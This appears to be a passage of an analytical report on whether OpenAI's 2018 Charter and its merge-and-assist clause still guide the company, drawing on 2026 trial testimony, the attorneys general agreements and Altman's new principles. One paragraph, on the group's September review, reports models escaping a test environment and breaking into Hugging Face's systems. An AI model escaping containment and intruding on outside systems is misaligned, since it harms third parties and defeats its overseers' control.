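Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve former employees, testified that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She had worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI, including concentrations of power. During her years at OpenAI, she saw the company turn from research toward commercial products. OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving the team, and she left because she saw no other opening for the work she wanted to do. She said the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work.

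On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood how much computing power AI development takes. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Charter supports her answer less well than the mission does, because it commits OpenAI to being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which takes a great deal of computing power. One lawyer also asked whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, then withdrew the question. Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial live for The Verge, reported the exchange, and Lopatto shared the lawyer's doubt about why she was there. Campbell had never been an executive or director and had not witnessed any decision about Musk's donations. Her testimony is still useful on recruitment, but it concerned the mission, not the Charter's particular commitments.

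Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He thought the mission could outlast a change of structure, whereas for the twelve, the structure made the mission believable. He also estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had a large financial interest in the company surviving the case.

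OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam gave the strongest testimony that some staff meant what the Charter said. He described a 2018 staff meeting at which he told Musk that racing to build AGI was unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". At the next all-hands, his colleagues gave him a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", Piedmont Exedra reported. Achiam went on to speak in support of Altman and the company, which a current employee has reasons to do. But his story suggests that in 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter, many staff shared its concern about a reckless race.

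Former directors described how hard it was for the board to enforce such principles. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit that seemed built to resist investors' pressure. By 2023 the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, and McCauley said employees had begun to copy his dishonesty. Helen Toner, another director at the time, testified that the board discussed merging with Anthropic after firing Altman. A merger would have been the closest OpenAI had come to joining forces with a safety-minded rival, though the directors were trying to resolve a crisis, not applying the Charter's test of who was closest to AGI.

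Musk's lawyers used language much like Markov's. When the twelve filed their brief, Marc Toberoff said that Altman had used the charitable mission as a "prop" to exploit Musk and "top AI talent". In closing arguments, Steven Molo said OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology or prioritize safety as its "founding charter" required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He probably meant the 2015 certificate, since OpenAI said in the 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less.

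The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*). His lawyers had argued that OpenAI breached a charitable trust created by his donations of $38 million. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had misled the people who came to work there.

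## Whether the Charter still carries weight inside OpenAI

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, more than eight years after the company published it. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, reported that month that the page still contained the merge-and-assist clause. However, OpenAI could keep the page online without considering itself bound by the text or expecting its staff to use it. Since October 2025 it has also had a legal reason to keep it up.

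### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring, and both asked for a commitment on the Charter. In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promised that its new public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This clearly obliges the PBC to publish the Charter, but less clearly to follow its principles, because the words "will use" appear in a description of the document. A lawyer for the state would presumably argue that those words are also a promise.

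Delaware's own summary is worded more strongly. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) says OpenAI's commitments include "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter to carry out the mission. But this is a press release, and Not For Private Gain lists the matching paragraph of Delaware's formal statement as a commitment to publish.

OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring plan did not mention the Charter, so critics feared that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) would not inherit it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) therefore counts OpenAI's adoption of the Charter as a gain, because it recommitted OpenAI to the merge-and-assist clause. The statement quotes an attorney in the Delaware office who told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". The group also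 thought the clause would guard against the common mistake of equating the mission with building AGI. But it acknowledged that the clause would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote that statement, was similarly guarded in a November 2025 podcast interview. He would have liked to see some of the Charter in the certificate, but the attorneys general had done more than he expected by referring to it at all. He thought the Charter would at least guide their oversight of the company, even if it did not guide the company itself. The episode summary in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* goes further than Whitmer did, describing the Charter as something that "remains binding".

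Putting a promise in the certificate gives more people a way to enforce it. The certificate includes the mission, and 80,000 Hours notes that shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company could sue if directors ignored safety for profit. Those shareholders would have no comparable basis for suing over the merge-and-assist clause. California's attorney general would have to take OpenAI to a San Francisco court to enforce the promise about the Charter. Employees are not parties to the agreement, so they could complain to the attorney general but probably could not sue under it.

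The Charter is also less protected against editing than the mission is. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission in its certificate, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents. Neither requirement mentions changes to the Charter. The agreement refers to the Charter "as published at" its web address, but doesn't make clear whether that means the text of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI posts there later. If it means the latter, OpenAI could delete the clause and still be publishing the Charter as the agreement defines it.

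### Whether the clause could still work

Under the old operating agreement, the duty to the Charter's principles came ahead of profit across the whole business. The PBC's directors must now disregard shareholders' financial interests only on "safety and security issues", and can weigh those interests against the mission on other matters. If a careful rival came close to AGI first, a decision to stop competing could fall into either category. It would avoid a reckless race, which is a safety concern, but it would also give up a market to help a competitor, which is plainly a commercial decision. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

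The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could enforce part of the clause, since it can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested delays twice. But halting releases would only slow OpenAI down, not assist anyone. The wider nonprofit board has divided duties. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, nine of the 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. The exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

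The clause may soon apply in practice. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he was right, a close competitor could plausibly have met the Charter's example of a trigger. OpenAI could reply that the competitor did not share its values, or that OpenAI was still ahead, since the clause covers only a project that comes close "before we do".

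In November 2025 the group asked OpenAI to disclose how it would put the clause into practice. Ten months later the group was still asking, and wanted the disclosure included in the PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission. The group wrote that OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it regarded the obligation.

The group's September review rated OpenAI "compliant" on publishing the Charter, which only required keeping it online, but "potentially noncompliant" on the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The second rating followed an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The group is a critic of OpenAI and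 did not know what the directors had considered.

### The five principles of April 2026

Altman published a new statement of principles six months after the restructuring. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission and named five principles that guide OpenAI's work:

- **Democratization:** resisting the concentration of power in a few hands.
- **Empowerment:** building products that help people achieve their own goals, with wide freedom in how they use them.
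- **Universal prosperity:** spreading AI's economic benefits, partly by building huge amounts of infrastructure to make it cheap.
- **Resilience:** working with other companies, governments and society on the risks AI creates.
- **Adaptability:** changing positions as OpenAI learns more.

AGI appears 12 times in the Charter and twice in Altman's new statement, which is more than double the length. Some of the difference is vocabulary, since Altman also writes of "superintelligence" and "truly general AI". But the subject has changed too. Much of the Charter is about how OpenAI should behave as AGI approaches, while Altman writes more about products people already use and the data centers needed to run them.

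| Subject | Charter (2018) | *Our principles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate it | Resist its concentration, and bring democratic processes into key decisions about AI |
| Duty | Primary fiduciary duty to humanity; minimize conflicts of interest | No equivalent |
| Other developers | Stop competing with a careful project that nears AGI first, and assist it | Collaborate with "other AGI efforts" when serious problems require it |
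| Capabilities | OpenAI must be at the cutting edge | No such requirement, but a defense of buying huge amounts of computing power |
| Research | Provide public goods, with less traditional publishing over time | No commitment to publish |

The passage on other AGI efforts comes closest to the merge-and-assist clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with those efforts, and with governments and international agencies, to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the clause in one respect, because it could apply while OpenAI was in the lead. But it is an expectation, whereas the clause is a commitment, and it would not require OpenAI to stop competing in favor of another project.

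Altman's later remarks fit the new wording better than the old. In September 2026 he told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to address safety risks, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). A pact would require commitments from every company that joined, while under the clause only OpenAI would step aside.

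In the 2026 principles, Altman also sides with the employees who wanted to release GPT-2. He says OpenAI's nervousness about releasing the model was, in retrospect, "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading to the company's strategy of releasing models gradually and learning from the results.

Adaptability, which Altman had defended in his 2020 email to staff, is now one of the principles. It makes the other four harder to enforce, because a leader can justify departing from one of them by saying that OpenAI has learned something new. For example, Altman says the company may at times have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. He also promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change, and an employee could hold him to that. But his statement does not mention the Charter, so readers have to infer whether the Charter's principles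 have changed.

### Replacement or addition

Some press coverage treated the new principles as a replacement for the Charter. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026) reported that the five commitments "replace a founding charter". The headline of TechRadar's *'We will learn quickly and course-correct'* contrasted the future Altman described with the one OpenAI started with.

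OpenAI itself has provided better evidence for this reading. In the public policy agenda it published on June 3, 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles that shape how we build AI" and how it engages in public policy. It listed Altman's five principles and did not mention the Charter. That omission is more significant than it would be in a document only about policy, because OpenAI said the principles also shape how it builds AI, which is what the Charter was meant to guide.

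OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general are the main evidence that Altman's statement added to the Charter rather than replacing it. OpenAI told California that the Charter describes the principles its business "will use", and it cannot end that agreement without the state's written consent. Replacing the Charter would have risked a dispute with the officials who had just let OpenAI restructure. The Charter page also still introduces its contents as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". Much of the statement is also compatible with the Charter, since a company can resist concentrations of power and give users more freedom while still promising to assist a rival.

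Formally, then, the newer document is better described as adding to the Charter than as replacing it. OpenAI's leaders may now think of the Charter as replaced, judging by which document they cite when they explain the company to outsiders. The difference would matter most to an employee who thought it was time to invoke the merge-and-assist clause. The employee could cite the Charter, which OpenAI has promised two states it will publish, but a manager could respond by citing the newer document, which the chief executive signed and which has no such clause.

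### What employees appeal to

Staff deciding whether to release a model now have more specific documents than either set of principles. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to judge whether a model has crossed them. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, and the company can face penalties under California law for failing to follow it. Not For Private Gain considers the newer framework weaker and the older one out of date. Even so, an engineer who wants to know whether a model can ship would learn more from these frameworks than from the Charter's promise to make AGI safe. OpenAI's more detailed rules may therefore have reduced the Charter's daily use, whatever the company's leaders think of it.

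A dispute in October 2026 is one example of what safety staff appeal to when they disagree with OpenAI. After the company fired three of them, they wrote to its safety overseers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintained that they had acted "in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time". Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to humans. The three denied leaking to the press and asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors under clear rules. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

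The three never mention the Charter, although its promise to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions" is very close to what they were defending and would have helped their case. They relied instead on the mission, recent practice and Altman's public commitment that September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. The omission suggests that they did not expect quoting the Charter to win the argument. It is somewhat more informative than most omissions because they knew the company well and were addressing the people best placed to enforce its principles. It is still weak evidence, since people who have just lost their jobs may reasonably cite a month-old promise rather than one from 2018.

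Many of their colleagues share the worry about a race expressed in the Charter. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Korbak and his co-authors count 394 signatories from OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement doesn't mention the Charter, but one company's principles would have been out of place in a text for employees of several. The signatories wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The merge-and-assist clause is a promise to slow down unilaterally, so the OpenAI employees who signed presumably doubted that such promises would be enough.

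Staff can still change their leaders' minds. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe one such reversal by Brockman, whom Hao had heard reciting the Charter seven years earlier. That employees can influence Brockman does not show that the Charter does, because staff can win an argument on many grounds, including the threat to leave.

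There is even less evidence about routine management. OpenAI's interview guide and the recollections of the engineer who worked there in 2024 and 2025 don't show what managers now look for in a performance review, what new employees learn about the Charter in their first week, or whether OpenAI still ties pay to it. Hao reported in 2020 that it did, but the company was then a small fraction of its present size, and the report can't be assumed to hold in 2026.
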